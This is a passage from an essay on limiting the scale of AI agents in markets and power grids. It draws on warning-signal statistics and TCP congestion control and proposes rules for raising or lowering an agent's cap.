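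Studies of past disasters can also make warning signs look more reliable than they are. In *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (2012), Boettiger and Hastings simulated populations that sometimes collapsed by chance, without approaching a tipping point. When they looked only at the populations that had collapsed, many seemed to show warning signs. A researcher who studies only famous crashes makes the same selection and doesn't count the false alarms.

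An alarm that is usually wrong can still be useful if responding to it costs little. Take the agent that manages a city's home batteries, where halving its scale costs $20 million a year and a blackout costs $2 billion. If the yearly chance of a blackout is 1% and halving the scale would prevent it, a permanent cap at half scale would only break even. Suppose an alarm sounds in 80% of the weeks before a blackout and in 10% of all other weeks. Fewer than one alarm in 500 would be real. But halving the scale only in weeks with an alarm would cost about $2 million a year and prevent $16 million of expected damage.

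The absence of an alarm is much less informative. In this example, a week without one still has more than a fifth of the usual risk, so an operator shouldn't raise a cap just because there was no alarm.

### Conditions for changing a cap

Computers on the internet have long adjusted their own footprint without a model of the whole network. In October 1986, congestion cut the data rate between two sites in Berkeley, about 400 yards apart, from 32,000 bits per second to 40. In *Congestion Avoidance and Control* (1988), Van Jacobson described a remedy in which each computer raises its sending limit slowly while its data arrives and cuts the limit sharply when some goes missing. Versions of this rule still govern much of the internet's traffic.

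The rule also divides capacity fairly. Suppose a line can carry 100 units, and one computer sends 80 while another sends 20. When data goes missing, both halve their rates, to 40 and 10. Each then adds one unit at a time until the line is full again, at 65 and 35. After the next round, they send 57.5 and 42.5.

A computer that ignored the rule could take more than its share. The rule has lasted partly because operating systems include it by default, so most users never decide whether to follow it. Agents' caps would be more secure if they also came with the software by default. But computers find the network's limit by exceeding it, which is acceptable only because they can send lost data again. An agent in a power grid can't find the limit by causing a blackout, so it should respond to near misses and unexpectedly large effects.

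The table lists proposed conditions for a cap on agents in a market or grid. The numbers are starting points that a designer should adjust to the system.

| Change | When | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Raise | All of these hold: at least 20 clean and separate periods at the present cap, some of them under stress; effects close to predictions; no loss of reserves or regular buyers; a recent successful test of the off-switch; room in the total for all agents | At most 25%, for a few agents first |
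| Hold | Evidence is missing or mixed, or the supplier has updated the model | No change until tests are complete |
| Lower | Any of these happens: a near miss; effects at least 50% larger than predicted; a fall in reserves or buyers; a warning signal | By half, at once |

The cap falls faster than it rises because a cap that is too low for a month usually does less harm than one that is too high for a day. Sometimes the low cap does more harm, so an agent that cuts electricity demand when the grid is overloaded, for instance, needs a separate emergency limit that the grid operator can activate.

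Whoever profits from a higher limit shouldn't be the only one to approve it. The system's operator or regulator is best placed to set the limit, because it can see the total footprint and apply the same rule to rivals. The deployer can choose a lower limit and enforce it across all its copies of the agent, and the agent can go lower still when an order looks unusual. None of them should need permission to lower the limit. Any temporary increase should expire automatically, or it may last for years, as Citigroup's did.

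A regulator could apply this to the pension fund by asking brokers how many instructions are waiting at each price. It shouldn't publish the answer, since other traders might sell to trigger those instructions. If it found a large cluster at a 1% fall, it could set a ceiling on daily sales that should keep the price drop to 0.5%. By the agent's square-root rule, the ceiling would be 625,000 shares a day. The fund could then sell its 4 million shares in seven days, provided the price recovered between one day's sales and the next.
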